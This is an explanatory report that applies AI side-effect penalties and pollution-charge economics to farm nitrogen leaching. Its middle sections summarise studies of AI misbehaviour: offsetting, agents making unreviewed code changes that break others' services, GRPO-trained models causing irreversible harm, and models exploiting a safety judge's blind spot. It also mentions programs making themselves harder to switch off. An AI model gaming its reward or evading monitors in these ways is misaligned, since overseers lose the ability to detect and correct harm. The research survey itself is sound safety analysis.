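deviation = average over all states of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0)

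The baseline is the state the world would be in if the program had acted differently, usually by doing nothing. A state's reachability is 1 if the world is already in it, and shrinks by a discount factor for each step needed to reach it.

Suppose the groundwater under the maize field has two states, clean and polluted. A dose of 183 kg/ha pollutes it, but a dose of 120 kg/ha does not. Polluted groundwater takes 50 years to clear. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, the reachability of clean water falls from 1 to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Polluted water becomes easier to reach, but the formula ignores increases. The deviation is therefore (0.39 + 0) ÷ 2, or about 0.2. The larger dose yields 602 kg more maize, so β must exceed about 3,050 for the penalty to outweigh the extra maize.

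This example shows two weaknesses. Without discounting, the penalty is zero because the water eventually becomes clean again. Once the groundwater counts as polluted, further nitrate adds no penalty unless the designer divides pollution into finer levels.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the program a set of extra goals and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

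reward = task reward − λ × (sum of changes in attainable value ÷ sum of attainable values after doing nothing)

Here are three invented goals for the field:

| Extra goal | Attainable value after doing nothing | After fertilising | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large barley crop next year | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Clean well water | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Flower-rich meadow | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **20** | | **6** |

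The penalty is λ × 6 ÷ 20, or 0.2 with the researchers' default λ of 0.67, in a test where completing the task earned a reward of 1. The improvement in next year's barley also counts as a change. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because a program could otherwise make itself harder to switch off without a penalty.

The extra goals in their experiments were random. The program moved around small grids, where it could reach its target square by pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner or by taking a longer route. As few as five random goals discouraged the damage in the crate test. This works because many goals depend on the same things, so protecting some of them tends to protect others. The choice of λ still matters, because the program never reached its target when λ was above 1.

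*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ during use and guarantees a bound on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. On a farm, someone would have to find out which seasons had too much leaching to calibrate λ this way.

### Harm compared with a reference action

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count an action as harmful when its outcome is worse than a chosen reference action would have produced:

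score = outcome − β × probability of doing worse than under the reference action

In their introductory example, four patients each have two treatment decisions. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Replacing the second operation with medication lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

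They also tested the method on 60 months of data for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. A policy trained on the outcome alone scored 6.06, with a harm rate of 26.8%. A β of 3 lowered the score to 5.32 and the harm rate to 12.2%, and a β of 7 lowered them to 5.10 and 6.5%. These figures are statistical estimates from logged treatments and assume that the data include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

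On the maize field, a dose of 183 kg/ha earns 602 kg more profit on average than the reference dose of 120. If profit at each dose follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,500 kg between years, the larger dose does worse in 39% of years when the two doses' results are unrelated, and in 26% when their correlation is 0.8. Researchers cannot estimate this correlation from patient records, because nobody sees the same patient's result under both treatments, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. Agronomists can estimate it more easily by applying both doses to neighbouring strips in the same season.

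The method protects the farmer but not the neighbours, because it measures harm in the same outcome that the policy maximises. A designer who wants to protect the well must also define an outcome for water quality. The larger dose would then do worse on that outcome in nearly every year, so the harm rate would be near 100% whether the extra leaching was 1 kg or 16 kg. Li and colleagues define a second measure, harm value, that accounts for the size of the loss and would suit leaching better.

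### What does "do nothing" mean on a farm?

Most of these general penalties treat inaction as harmless. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the counterexample of a program driving a car on a highway, which will probably crash if it does nothing. Leaving a crop unfertilised does slower damage, through soil mining. If each year's harvest removes 60 kg/ha of nitrogen while seed and air supply 23.5 kg/ha, the soil loses 36.5 kg/ha a year, or 365 kg/ha in ten years.

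The effect on an optimiser depends on which version of inaction the designer chooses.

The **starting-state baseline** is the field as it was on the day the optimiser took over, so the penalty also covers natural changes. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the program took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. On a farm, the same penalty would discourage the optimiser from letting the crop use up the nitrate that was in the soil at sowing.

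The **inaction from the start** baseline is a field that nobody has fertilised since the optimiser arrived. After ten years its soil is poor, so an optimiser that has kept its own soil fertile differs greatly from the baseline. Attainable utility preservation penalises that difference, and the optimiser can reduce the penalty by running down the soil. Krakovna and colleagues call this "offsetting". In their test, a program rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

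The **inaction-at-each-step** baseline compares applying this week's dose with skipping it on the same field, so the comparison never accumulates ten years of soil mining. But most of the damage from a dose may come months later. To include it, the designer must simulate the field with and without the dose far enough ahead. The planning programs that Turner and colleagues tested looked nine steps ahead. With weekly decisions, nine steps from mid-April would end in mid-June, long before the autumn rain.

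Step-by-step comparison also removes the incentive for good repairs. Lindner and colleagues discuss a program that opens a front door, letting in wind that will knock over a vase unless the door is closed. The program is penalised when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. On a farm, planting a cover crop to take up leftover nitrate is like closing the door. The optimiser has already been penalised for the leaching that the fertiliser would cause, so planting the cover crop does not reduce its penalty. If the penalty covers gains as well as losses, planting the crop may even increase it.

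A general penalty on change can also block other kinds of help. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated a person trapped in a vat that stood between a program and its goal. Without a penalty, the program smashed the vat to get past, which freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. A side-effect penalty reduced this to 0.3%. Adding a separate reward for the person's welfare raised it to 99.8%.

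Designers can compare the optimiser with a policy they already consider safe, rather than with inaction, as Amodei and colleagues suggested. For the wheat field in the worked balance, that policy could be to apply just enough nitrogen to replace what the harvest removes, about 167 kg/ha. Such a baseline protects the soil, but the optimiser isn't penalised for nitrogen losses that the reference policy would also cause. If the reference were standard practice at Lelystad, a loss of 45 kg/ha would count as no harm.

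### Groundwater outside the model

Suppose the program's description of the world covers the crop, the root zone and the weather, but not the groundwater. Two nitrogen doses may then lead to the same described state while sending different amounts of nitrate to the well. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both calculate their penalties from that description, so they penalise the two doses equally. Increasing β or λ leaves the difference at zero, and so does adding random goals, because each goal is also a function of the described state.

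The penalty could even encourage leaching. A large dose of fertiliser makes the root zone differ from that of an unfertilised field, and heavy irrigation removes the difference by washing out the extra nitrate. Under a baseline of inaction from the start, a program could therefore lower its penalty by flushing nitrate towards the well. This is the same kind of offsetting as putting the vase back on the belt. None of the studies above tested it, but it follows from the formulas.

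Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a theoretical reason for preserving options, and their proof assumes that the program observes the full state. They imagine a designer who will reveal the true objective later, with a chance p at each step. Until then, the best policy maximises:

(1 − p) × expected reward now + p × expected future value once the true objective is known

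A program that cannot observe groundwater cannot judge how well it could later serve an objective that includes clean wells.

Designers can fix part of this by including leaching in the simulator's state, as the DSSAT studies did. But they must then know in advance that nitrate matters, and the general penalties were meant to work without that knowledge.

### A penalty compared with feedback

Three of the 2026 studies tested language models, and none involved farming. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave pairs of agents separate coding tasks in a shared set of files. An agent that needed a change to its partner's file was supposed to ask a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, the partner often made the change itself, which the researchers call a favour. The obvious version of each change broke a service belonging to an absent team, although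 a safe version always existed. The agents' rewards did not depend on that service, much as a farm's profit does not depend on a neighbour's well.

The researchers then tried a penalty for harmful favours and two kinds of automatic feedback. Each condition had 200 tasks, in 20 runs with a single model. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Condition | Favours | Harmful favours | Share harmful |
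|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 43.9% |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 24.1% |
| Feedback listing recently edited files after a failure | 165 | 42 | 25.5% |
| Feedback identifying the code that caused the failure | 174 | 36 | 20.7% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, but it also reduced cooperation, and the task completion rate of agents who needed help fell by 7 percentage points. Most of the reduction in harmful favours came from agents choosing safer ways to help rather than helping less. If 43.9% of the remaining 141 favours had still been harmful, there would have been about 62 harmful favours instead of 34. With feedback, the agents made safer changes while helping more often. The harmful shares under the three interventions are too close to rank with so few runs.

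Feedback may work less well on farms. The agents learned about each failure soon enough to adjust their next change, whereas a farmer may wait years for nitrate to show up in a well. The agents also always had a harmless alternative, while reducing losses in the Dutch wheat program meant giving up grain. Finally, a conventional network trained in a crop simulator has to be retrained because it can't act on a written warning as a language model can.

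### When a larger penalty changes little

*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows why raising a penalty that has failed can achieve little under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models. The model attempts the same task several times. GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then reinforces attempts with positive scores and discourages those with negative ones.

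Here is an invented group of eight attempts at a task with a hidden hazard. Checking for the hazard first costs 0.1 points.

| Attempts | Reward | Standardised | Reward with 8× penalty | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six act at once and succeed | 1 | 0.39 | 1 | 0.38 |
| One checks first and succeeds | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| One acts at once and causes harm | −4 | −2.65 | −32 | −2.65 |

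The larger penalty also increases the standard deviation, so the harmful attempt gets the same value as before. Now suppose the hazard is absent, seven attempts act immediately and one checks first. The cautious attempt has the lowest reward and also gets −2.65. Training therefore discourages a check that lowers the reward by 0.1 points as strongly as a disaster that lowers it by 32.

Dong and colleagues tested this on 1,295 simulated office tasks. The users' requests were harmless, but in about 12% of episodes a hidden hazard meant that acting without a check could do irreversible damage. The table gives the percentage of hazardous episodes in which three small language models caused harm:

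| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 84.8 | 78.9 |
| GRPO | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| GRPO, penalty × 4 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| GRPO, penalty × 8 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.9 |
| GRPO, limit on harm with a rising multiplier | 99.1 | 97.2 | 96.8 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 81.6 | 56.9 |

Training with GRPO made every model more dangerous, and neither a larger penalty nor an adaptive multiplier fixed this. TAP, the researchers' own method, keeps the standardisation but gives the worst attempts in each group far more weight. Only the models trained with TAP did better than the untrained models, and they still caused harm in more than half of the hazardous episodes.

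The arithmetic applies to any optimiser trained with GRPO, including a language model that recommends fertiliser. But leaching usually differs from the damage in the office tasks, where most attempts did none and a few did a great deal. On the maize field, every extra kilogram of fertiliser leaches a little. Attempts with different doses therefore leach different amounts, so a larger penalty changes which attempt scores best, and standardising the scores preserves that order. Extreme rain, like that at Lelystad in 2020, is closer to the case Dong and colleagues studied.

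### Harm in a judge's blind spot

A penalty also depends on how the harm is detected. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models to respond safely, using a commercial AI judge called Jev. For each response to a harmful request, Jev estimates the probability that the response is harmful, and the model's reward is 1 minus that probability. Before training, they checked Jev against human labels, and it rated 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe with at least 93% confidence.

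Training a model against such a judge could have two results. The model might reduce the harm that the judge misses, but more slowly than the harm it detects, so that missed harm makes up a growing share of a shrinking total. The researchers call this concentration. Or the model might produce more of the harm that the judge misses, which they call escape.

A field with monitored drains shows the difference. Suppose an optimiser pays for nitrate that reaches the drains but not for nitrate that seeps below them:

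| | In the drains (kg/ha) | Below the drains (kg/ha) | Unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| Concentration | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| Escape | 4 | 16 | 80% |

The two cases have identical drain readings after training, and the unseen share rises in both. Only the amount below the drains shows whether the optimiser has reduced or increased the hidden pollution.

Lee and colleagues used a separate AI judge to estimate the harm that Jev missed. When they used the probability as the reward, this harm fell in all 11 training runs, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. In the main run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful requests, which is an example of concentration. When they converted the probability into a yes-or-no reward with a cut-off at 50%, the missed harm rose by 1.5 percentage points in one run and 1.7 in the other. This is an example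 of escape, and it happened even though the models did better on a standard safety test than they had before training.

The exact levels are uncertain. Human annotators judged only 13.3% of a sample of suspected misses to be harmful, and they often disagreed. The second judge can also miss some kinds of harm. When the researchers trained against a different judge, missed harm did not change according to one reference judge, but rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run according to another.

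These results come from chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they do not establish that a pass-or-fail nitrate test would push a farm optimiser towards escape. The measurement problem also applies to farm optimisers, because it depends only on what the reward does not measure. To tell concentration from escape on the drained field, someone would have to sample the water below the drains and keep those results out of the reward.

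## How can a regulator charge for pollution it cannot trace?

A regulator who cannot trace nitrate to a field can still measure it in the river and charge every farm upstream for the total. Economists call this an ambient charge. In theory it gives each farm the right incentive, and small groups of students in laboratory experiments have come fairly close to the predicted result. But each farm's bill depends on the rain and on what its neighbours do, and this problem gets worse as the number of farms grows.

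### Why an emissions tax needs a meter

The textbook remedy for pollution is a tax on each kilogram emitted, equal to the damage that kilogram does. If a factory's discharge does €5 of damage per kilogram and the tax is €5, the factory will prevent every kilogram that costs less than €5 to prevent. The regulator doesn't need to know the factory's costs, but it does need a meter on the pipe to measure the discharge.

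A field has no single pipe where a regulator could measure its pollution. In AERE's *The Management of Nonpoint-Source Pollution* (1991), a collection of workshop papers, the economists John Braden and Kathleen Segerson describe three gaps in what a regulator can know. Metering the nitrate that leaves a whole field costs too much, and neither fertiliser purchases nor river samples show how much one farm has lost. They point out that a regulator might work around any one of these gaps, but all three together make the problem hard.

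Even a perfect meter on every field would not guarantee that a tax on runoff matched the damage. The USDA Economic Research Service, in *Economics of Water Quality Protection*, notes that such a tax controls the average amount of runoff, while damage can also depend on how much the amount varies. Suppose yearly damage equals the square of the load in kilograms. A field that loses 10 kg every year does 100 units of damage a year. A field that alternates between 0 and 20 kg does 200 units a year on average, but pays the same tax over time.

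### Charging for results or for practices

Economists therefore looked for something else to charge for. The Economic Research Service distinguishes performance-based incentives, which depend on runoff or the quality of the shared water, from design-based incentives, which depend on what the farmer buys and does. Design-based incentives include charges on inputs, payments for particular ways of tilling, and charges on the runoff that a model predicts from a farmer's practices. This last type relies on the model, like the leaching penalties in the crop simulations.

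Farmers can work out a design-based charge before they act, and it doesn't depend on what their neighbours do. However, it is only loosely linked to harm. The Economic Research Service judges design-based incentives generally superior, but describes its rankings as subjective and based only on theory.

Economists have also disagreed about which design-based charge is best. Earlier work held that taxing management practices was better than taxing estimated runoff. Smith and Tomasi's *Multiple Agents, and Agricultural Nonpoint-Source Water Pollution Control Policies* shows that the two are equally efficient when farmers know their own profits, the regulator does not, and running either scheme costs nothing. In practice running costs differ, so the choice may depend on whether management practices or estimated runoff is cheaper to check.

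### Deriving the ambient charge

Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, took the performance-based route. The conference paper preceded a 1988 article that most later work on the subject builds on. The regulator measures the pollution x in the water, sets a target, and sends each farm a bill:

- if x is above the target: payment = t × (x − target) + k
- otherwise: payment = t × (x − target)

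Here t is a rate per kilogram and k is a fixed penalty. When pollution is below the target, the second formula applies and gives a negative payment, so the farm receives money.

Take k as zero for now, and suppose each kilogram in the river does d euros of damage. Society wants to minimise:

every farm's abatement cost + d × expected pollution

Abatement means whatever a farm does to reduce its losses. Farm A wants to minimise:

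A's abatement cost + t × (expected pollution − target)

Suppose farm A abates a little more, which lowers expected pollution by m kilograms. Society avoids damage worth d × m, and the farm's expected bill falls by t × m. If t equals d, the farm gains what society gains, so it abates as much as is best for society. The neighbours' pollution raises the bill and the target lowers it, but farm A can change neither, so they do not affect its choice.

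The same reasoning applies to every other farm. The regulator never observes any of them, and each can use whatever method is cheapest on its own land. Farmers also have a reason to use private knowledge, for example by holding back fertiliser when they expect heavy rain.

The fixed penalty alone can give the farm the same incentive. If one more kilogram of abatement lowers the chance of missing the target by one percentage point, a penalty of €500 makes that kilogram worth €5 to the farm. But to set the penalty, the regulator has to know how much abatement changes that chance. With a constant rate, and constant damage of €5 per kilogram, the regulator only has to know the damage.

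### An example with two farms

Suppose farms A and B drain into one river, where each kilogram of nitrogen does €5 of damage. Without a charge, A loses 120 kg of nitrogen a year and B loses 60 kg. If A cuts its losses by *a* kilograms, it spends 0.05*a*² euros, and the last kilogram cut costs 0.1*a* euros. If B cuts its losses by *b* kilograms, it spends 0.125*b*² euros, and the last kilogram cut costs 0.25*b* euros.

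If each farm pays €5 for every kilogram in the river, A cuts 50 kg (where 0.1a = 5) and B cuts 20 kg (where 0.25b = 5), which leaves 110 kg. Each farm pays 5 × 110 = €550, so the regulator collects €1,100 for €550 of damage. To collect only as much as the damage, the regulator could charge each farm €2.50 per kilogram instead. But each farm would then stop cutting when its last kilogram cost €2.50 to cut.

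| | No charge | Each pays €5 per kg in the river | Each pays €2.50 per kg in the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut by A (kg) | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Cut by B (kg) | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Nitrogen in the river (kg) | 180 | 110 | 145 |
| Damage (€) | 900 | 550 | 725 |
| Cost of the cuts (€) | 0 | 175 | 44 |
| Damage plus cost of cuts (€) | 900 | 725 | 769 |
| Money collected (€) | 0 | 1,100 | 725 |

A metered tax of €5 per kg would produce the same cuts as the full ambient charge, but A would pay only for its own 70 kg (€350) and B only for its own 40 kg (€200).

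Setting a target lets the regulator lower the bills without weakening the incentive. With a target of 110 kg, each farm pays nothing in an average year, and another kilogram still costs it €5. Refunding a fixed sum has the same effect, but refunding half of each farm's bill would weaken the incentive, because an extra kilogram would then cost the farm only €2.50.

### Hidden effort in teams

Economists had already studied this problem in the workplace. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) examines groups whose members can see what the team produces but not how hard the others work. Suppose two partners share their income equally, and an extra hour of work by either earns the firm €20. The partner who works that hour receives only €10, so both work too little, which economists call free riding.

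For each partner to gain the full €20 from their own extra hour of work, the firm would have to pay out €40 for every additional €20 it earned, which the partners cannot fund from their own income. Holmstrom concludes that someone outside the team has to run a scheme whose payments do not add up to the output. River pollution is also a team product, though an unwanted one, and the regulator is the outsider who can collect €1,100 for €550 of damage. Segerson sees no reason why an environmental charge should raise exactly the value of the damage.

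### Rain, neighbours and large groups

According to Millock and Salanie, models of this kind assume that everyone can observe total pollution (perhaps with some error), that each polluter takes the others' behaviour as given, and that polluters are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average bill. Critics have attacked all three assumptions and the fairness of the bills.

In the example, suppose the target is 110 kg and B cuts its 20 kg as intended, but A does nothing. The river then carries 160 kg, and B owes €250 because A did not act. *On the Acceptability of the Ambient Tax Mechanism* warns that people who pay to improve their own practices could face larger penalties because others shirk. Similarly, if a wet year washes an extra 20 kg into the river, each farm owes €100 that it could not have avoided.

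Farmers who dislike risk would pay to escape such a gamble, and their fear of a bad year can also distort how much they cut pollution. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that Holmstrom's solution does not generally produce the best effort when team members are risk-averse. The Economic Research Service similarly concludes that an ambient charge alone cannot meet an average pollution target at the lowest cost when farmers are risk-averse.

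The number of farms matters even more. Suppose 500 farms each lose 50 kg, and the target equals their total of 25,000 kg. If a wet year adds 10%, the extra damage is €12,500, but each farm owes that full amount, so the regulator collects €6.25 million. A farmer who had cut another 10 kg would have saved €50. The incentive is still €5 per kilogram, as in the theory, but the saving is tiny compared with the changes in the charge caused by the weather. *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden* (Karp, 1998) adds that if farmers think total pollution is fixed, they will treat the charge as a fixed cost and change nothing. The paper therefore limits its analysis to small groups, such as the farms in one watershed.

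A farmer's beliefs can weaken the charge even with two farms. If A's farmer thinks that only half of each kilogram saved would have reached the river, he or she responds as if the charge were €2.50, and A cuts 25 kg instead of 50. The Economic Research Service concludes that the regulator would have to know both how pollution moves and how each farmer believes it moves. Slow groundwater makes this harder, because a farmer may be paying now for nitrate that a predecessor applied.

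Large bills can also force farms to close even when their profits exceed the damage they cause. Without a target or refund, B pays €550 although its own pollution does only €200 of damage. It would close if its profit before the charge were between those amounts.

Karp argues that the bills might be smaller than this suggests if the rate changes over time. Suppose the regulator raises the rate while pollution is above the target and lowers it while pollution is below. Farms then have a second reason to cut, because cutting now reduces the rate they pay later. That reason is stronger when each farm pays for everyone's pollution. Once pollution settles at the target X, the rates for n identical farms are:

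- ambient charge: rate = full rate − αX/r
- metered tax: rate = full rate − αX/(rn)

The full rate is the rate the regulator would need if it kept the rate fixed, α is the speed of adjustment, and r is the interest rate. Suppose two identical farms emit 55 kg each, the full rate is €5, and αX/r is €4. The ambient rate is then €1, which each farm pays on the combined 110 kg, for a bill of €110. The metered rate is €3, which each farm pays on its own 55 kg, for a bill of €165. If αX/r is only €1, the order reverses, and each farm pays €440 under the ambient charge and about €248 under the metered tax. The lower bill under the ambient charge therefore depends on patient farmers and a rate that adjusts quickly.

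### When farms act together

The ambient charge is designed for farms that decide separately. If A and B agree to act as one business, each extra kilogram in the river costs them €10, because it adds €5 to each farm's bill. A would then cut 100 kg and B 40 kg, leaving 40 kg in the river. Their cuts would cost €700 and the remaining damage would be €200. The total of €900 is the same as with no charge, because the farms would spend up to €10 per kilogram to prevent €5 of damage.

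When damage rises faster than pollution, a regulator who uses Segerson's constant rate has to predict how much pollution will remain, which requires knowing the farms' costs. *A Damage Based Tax Mechanism for Regulation of Non-Point Emissions* (Hansen, 1998) raises this objection and proposes a charge based on the damage itself, which removes the need to know those costs and makes coalitions less likely.

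A regulator can also rely on farms cooperating. Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2016), in *Nonpoint source pollution*, tested the "average Pigouvian tax", an ambient charge divided by the number of polluters. In the two-farm example this is the split bill of €2.50 each, which fails when the farms decide separately. If they decide together, an extra kilogram costs them €5 between them, so they make the right cuts of 50 kg and 20 kg, and their combined payments equal the damage. The regulator therefore needs to know whether farms cooperate before choosing the full or the split charge.

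### A charge held in reserve

*Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson and Wu, 2003) suggests that the regulator might never need to collect the charge. Farmers first get a chance to meet a water-quality target voluntarily. If they meet it, the regulator imposes no charge and the offer continues. If they miss it, the regulator pays for the research needed to set an ambient charge, then imposes the charge permanently. The charge applies to pollution above a cutoff, which can be lower than the target.

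The cutoff makes the threat work. Suppose it equals the target. A single farm could then do nothing for a year, face the charge, meet the target from then on and owe nothing. It would have saved a year of abatement costs. With a lower cutoff, a farm that meets the target late still pays every year for the gap. Segerson and Wu show that complying from the start is the farm's best choice when:

cutoff ≤ target − r × C ÷ t

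C is the yearly cost of meeting the target, r is the interest rate and t is the charge per kilogram. Farm A's share of the cuts costs €125 a year. At 5% interest and €5 per kilogram, the gap has to be at least 0.05 × 125 ÷ 5 = 1.25 kg. The charge on 1.25 kg is €6.25 a year, and paying that every year forever is equivalent to paying €125 today, which is the amount A would save by waiting.

With two farms and a target of 110 kg, a cutoff of 108.75 kg is therefore low enough for both to comply, if each expects the other to. But if A expects B to do nothing, meeting the target would mean cutting 70 kg alone at a cost of €245 a year, and A would rather wait for the charge. Both farms doing nothing is therefore also a stable outcome. A much lower cutoff, such as 60 kg, makes the charge so high that A would cut the 70 kg alone, and B could avoid the charge without cutting anything.

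Segerson and Wu prove that the regulator can remove both bad outcomes by backdating the charge to the year the farms missed the target. A backdated charge would be harder to defend politically, and some farms might have new owners by the time the bill arrived. Farmers must also believe the threat, so the research and the charge must cost the regulator less than they are worth. A threat to cut farm subsidies would work the same way.

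### Laboratory tests

Researchers have tested these schemes by paying volunteers to run imaginary firms. *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008) compared a linear charge with a nonlinear one. Both charges brought emissions close to the best level for society when players could not communicate, but emissions fell considerably below that level when they could, as expected from the two-farm coalition. Scaling the charge could correct this. Changing the threshold at which the charge began did not affect average emissions, but it made individual decisions vary more, which wasted money.

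Suter, Vossler and colleagues, including Segerson, had already tested Segerson and Wu's threat at Cornell University in *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution* (2006). Each group had six players, and four groups tried each scheme. A player who did not abate emitted 20 units and earned 75,000 tokens a round, and abating by *a* units cost 13*a*³ tokens. The target was 72 units for the group, or 12 each, and the charge was 2,500 tokens for every unit above a threshold. A printed sheet showed all players the cost of each choice.

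With a threshold of 72, six players who each emitted 12 units would pay no charge and would each earn 68,344 tokens. If nobody abated, each would owe 120,000 tokens. With a threshold of 50, the group could do best by emitting 8 units each. But any one player could then gain about 10,800 tokens by returning to 12, so the theory still predicts that each player will emit 12.

In the schemes with a threat, a group that missed the target faced three rounds of charges. Depending on the scheme, the threshold was 66, 50, or 72 minus the number of units by which the group had missed the target. The table covers 18 rounds. Efficiency is 0% if nobody abates and 100% for the best possible result, assuming that damage rises in proportion to emissions.

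| Scheme | Rounds in which each of the four groups met the target voluntarily | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Charge from the start, threshold 72 | – | 81.5% |
| Charge from the start, threshold 50 | – | 64.3% |
| Threat, threshold 66 | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 79.9% |
| Threat, threshold 50 | 0, 5, 18, 0 | 75.4% |
| Threat, threshold depends on the miss | 0, 0, 0, 14 | 82.4% |
| Threat, threshold 50, players could talk | 18, 14, 18, 18 | 98.3% |

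The plain charge with a threshold of 72 worked fairly well, with average emissions of about 13.5 units per player. With a threshold of 50, players abated too much, emitting only about 10 units each. This conflicts with the 2008 finding that the threshold leaves average emissions unchanged. One possible reason is that the 2006 game had no random weather, so players could cooperate more easily without speaking. Suter and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with random pollution in which players did not cooperate this way.

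Without communication, the threat mostly failed, even though complying cost much less than the charge. Abating to 12 units cost a player 6,656 tokens a round, while missing the target with a threshold of 66 meant at least 45,000 tokens in charges if the group then emitted 72 units in each of the three charged rounds. In the first round with a threat, 58 of 72 players, or about 80%, abated enough. If each player has an 80% chance of complying, all six members of a group will comply only about 26% of the time. One player who abates too little can trigger the charge unless somebody else abates more than their share.

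Confusion probably explains some of that carelessness. In a small side test, the target depended only on a player's own emissions, and two of eight players still missed it in the first round. Letting groups talk for up to five minutes before every fifth round solved most of the problem. The only miss in those groups came from a player who typed the wrong number and later apologised.

Communication also has to be cheap. Sarr and colleagues found that the split charge reduced emissions when players could talk freely. In a thesis using the same kind of experiment, Sarr (2013) found that cooperation did not last when players had to communicate and pay for it. When paying to communicate was optional, they chose not to. Real neighbours can talk for free, but organising hundreds of farmers takes time and money.

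### Should clean water earn a payment?

Segerson's formula pays farms when pollution is below the target, but such payments have performed poorly in the laboratory. Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas (2005), in *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments*, compared four schemes in a game where players also suffered from the pollution. An input tax and an ambient charge without payments were both very efficient and reliable, and a group fine was fairly good. The charge combined with payments lowered social welfare compared with no policy and was very unreliable, probably because every player receives the full payment for each unit the group cuts, so the group can profit by cutting far too much.

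Dropping the payments weakens the incentive to abate when the weather varies. If pollution is below the target in half of all years, a kilogram of abatement saves the farm €5 only in the other half, so the farm's average incentive is €2.50. Segerson and Wu acknowledge that a charge without payments does not produce the best abatement when regulators judge compliance continually and the weather varies. A lower threshold restores most of the incentive, but it raises the bills and, in the 2006 experiment, led players to abate too much. The version that handles random weather correctly in theory therefore failed with real players.

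### More sensors, smaller groups

A regulator can reduce both the neighbour problem and the size of the bills by measuring the water in more places. Zia, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Heterogeneous Behavior of Non-Point-Source Polluters in a Spatial Game*, tested this with groups of six students on plots along a simulated river. Each student chose a production level x between 0 and 50 and earned:

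income = 35 − 0.0075 × (50 − x)²

Halving production from 50 to 25 therefore cost a student about 4.7 units of income. The students then received 10 × (threshold − measured concentration), or paid if the concentration was above the threshold. With one sensor below the last plot, all six shared one reading. With a second sensor halfway down the river, the three upstream students shared one reading and the three downstream students shared another. The sensors took either one reading per round or four at random times, in which case the highest set the payment.

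The researchers sorted the players' behaviour into four types, from "hypercompetitive" to "hypercooperative", and counted players as cooperative if they polluted less than pure self-interest would predict. The payments, the position of the sensors and the number of readings all changed how people behaved, and the effects differed along the river. Zia and colleagues conclude that a small investment in sensors could improve water quality a lot, though there is some evidence that further sensors add less. Cooperation by their definition is not always good for society, because players can cut pollution too much.

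In the simulated river, pollution from upstream plots raised the final reading more than pollution from downstream plots did. The students had a calculator that showed how each plot's production would change the reading and their profit. Without something similar, farmers would have to guess how much their own cuts lower the bill.

These experiments used small groups, usually of students, playing games that lasted about an hour or a few dozen rounds. Suter and Vossler (2014) instead recruited dairy farmers in upstate New York for *Towards an Understanding of The Performance of Ambient Tax Mechanisms*, and stress the importance of testing policies in such experiments. Outside the laboratory, one of the closest schemes to an ambient tax is a land tax in Florida's Everglades farming area, where the rate depends on the reduction in phosphorus across the whole basin.

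## What happened when governments limited or taxed farm nitrogen?

The Netherlands cut its national nitrogen surplus by about a third within five years of starting to tax farms on their surplus, but the tax then collapsed under legal challenges and protests from pig farmers. Danish quotas lasted longer and contributed to a similar fall. Fertiliser taxes elsewhere were mostly too low to change doses much, and the largely voluntary American approach missed its nitrogen target in the Chesapeake Bay. Farmers in the Florida Everglades cut phosphorus by more than half under a shared limit.

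| Scheme | What it charged or limited | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch minerals accounting system (MINAS) | Levy on each farm's surplus above an allowance | Ended in 2006; limits on manure and fertiliser use took its place |
| Danish nitrogen quotas | Total nitrogen each farm could apply | Relaxed from 2016; measures now vary by catchment |
| Fertiliser taxes in Austria, Finland, Norway and Sweden | Each kilogram of nitrogen bought | None remains |
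| Chesapeake Bay programme | Total load reaching the bay, with payments to farmers | Continues; main deadline moved from 2025 to 2040 |
| Everglades programme | Total phosphorus leaving the farming area, plus a land tax | Shared limit continues; the tax no longer depends on pollution |

### How the Dutch levy worked

By the 1980s the Netherlands had far more manure than its fields could absorb. The number of pigs rose from about 3 million in 1960 to over 11 million in 1984 (Wright and Mallia, 2008, *The Dutch Approach to the Implementation of the Nitrate Directive*). Most pig farms had little land and were on sandy soils in the south and east, which also supplied much of the country's drinking water.

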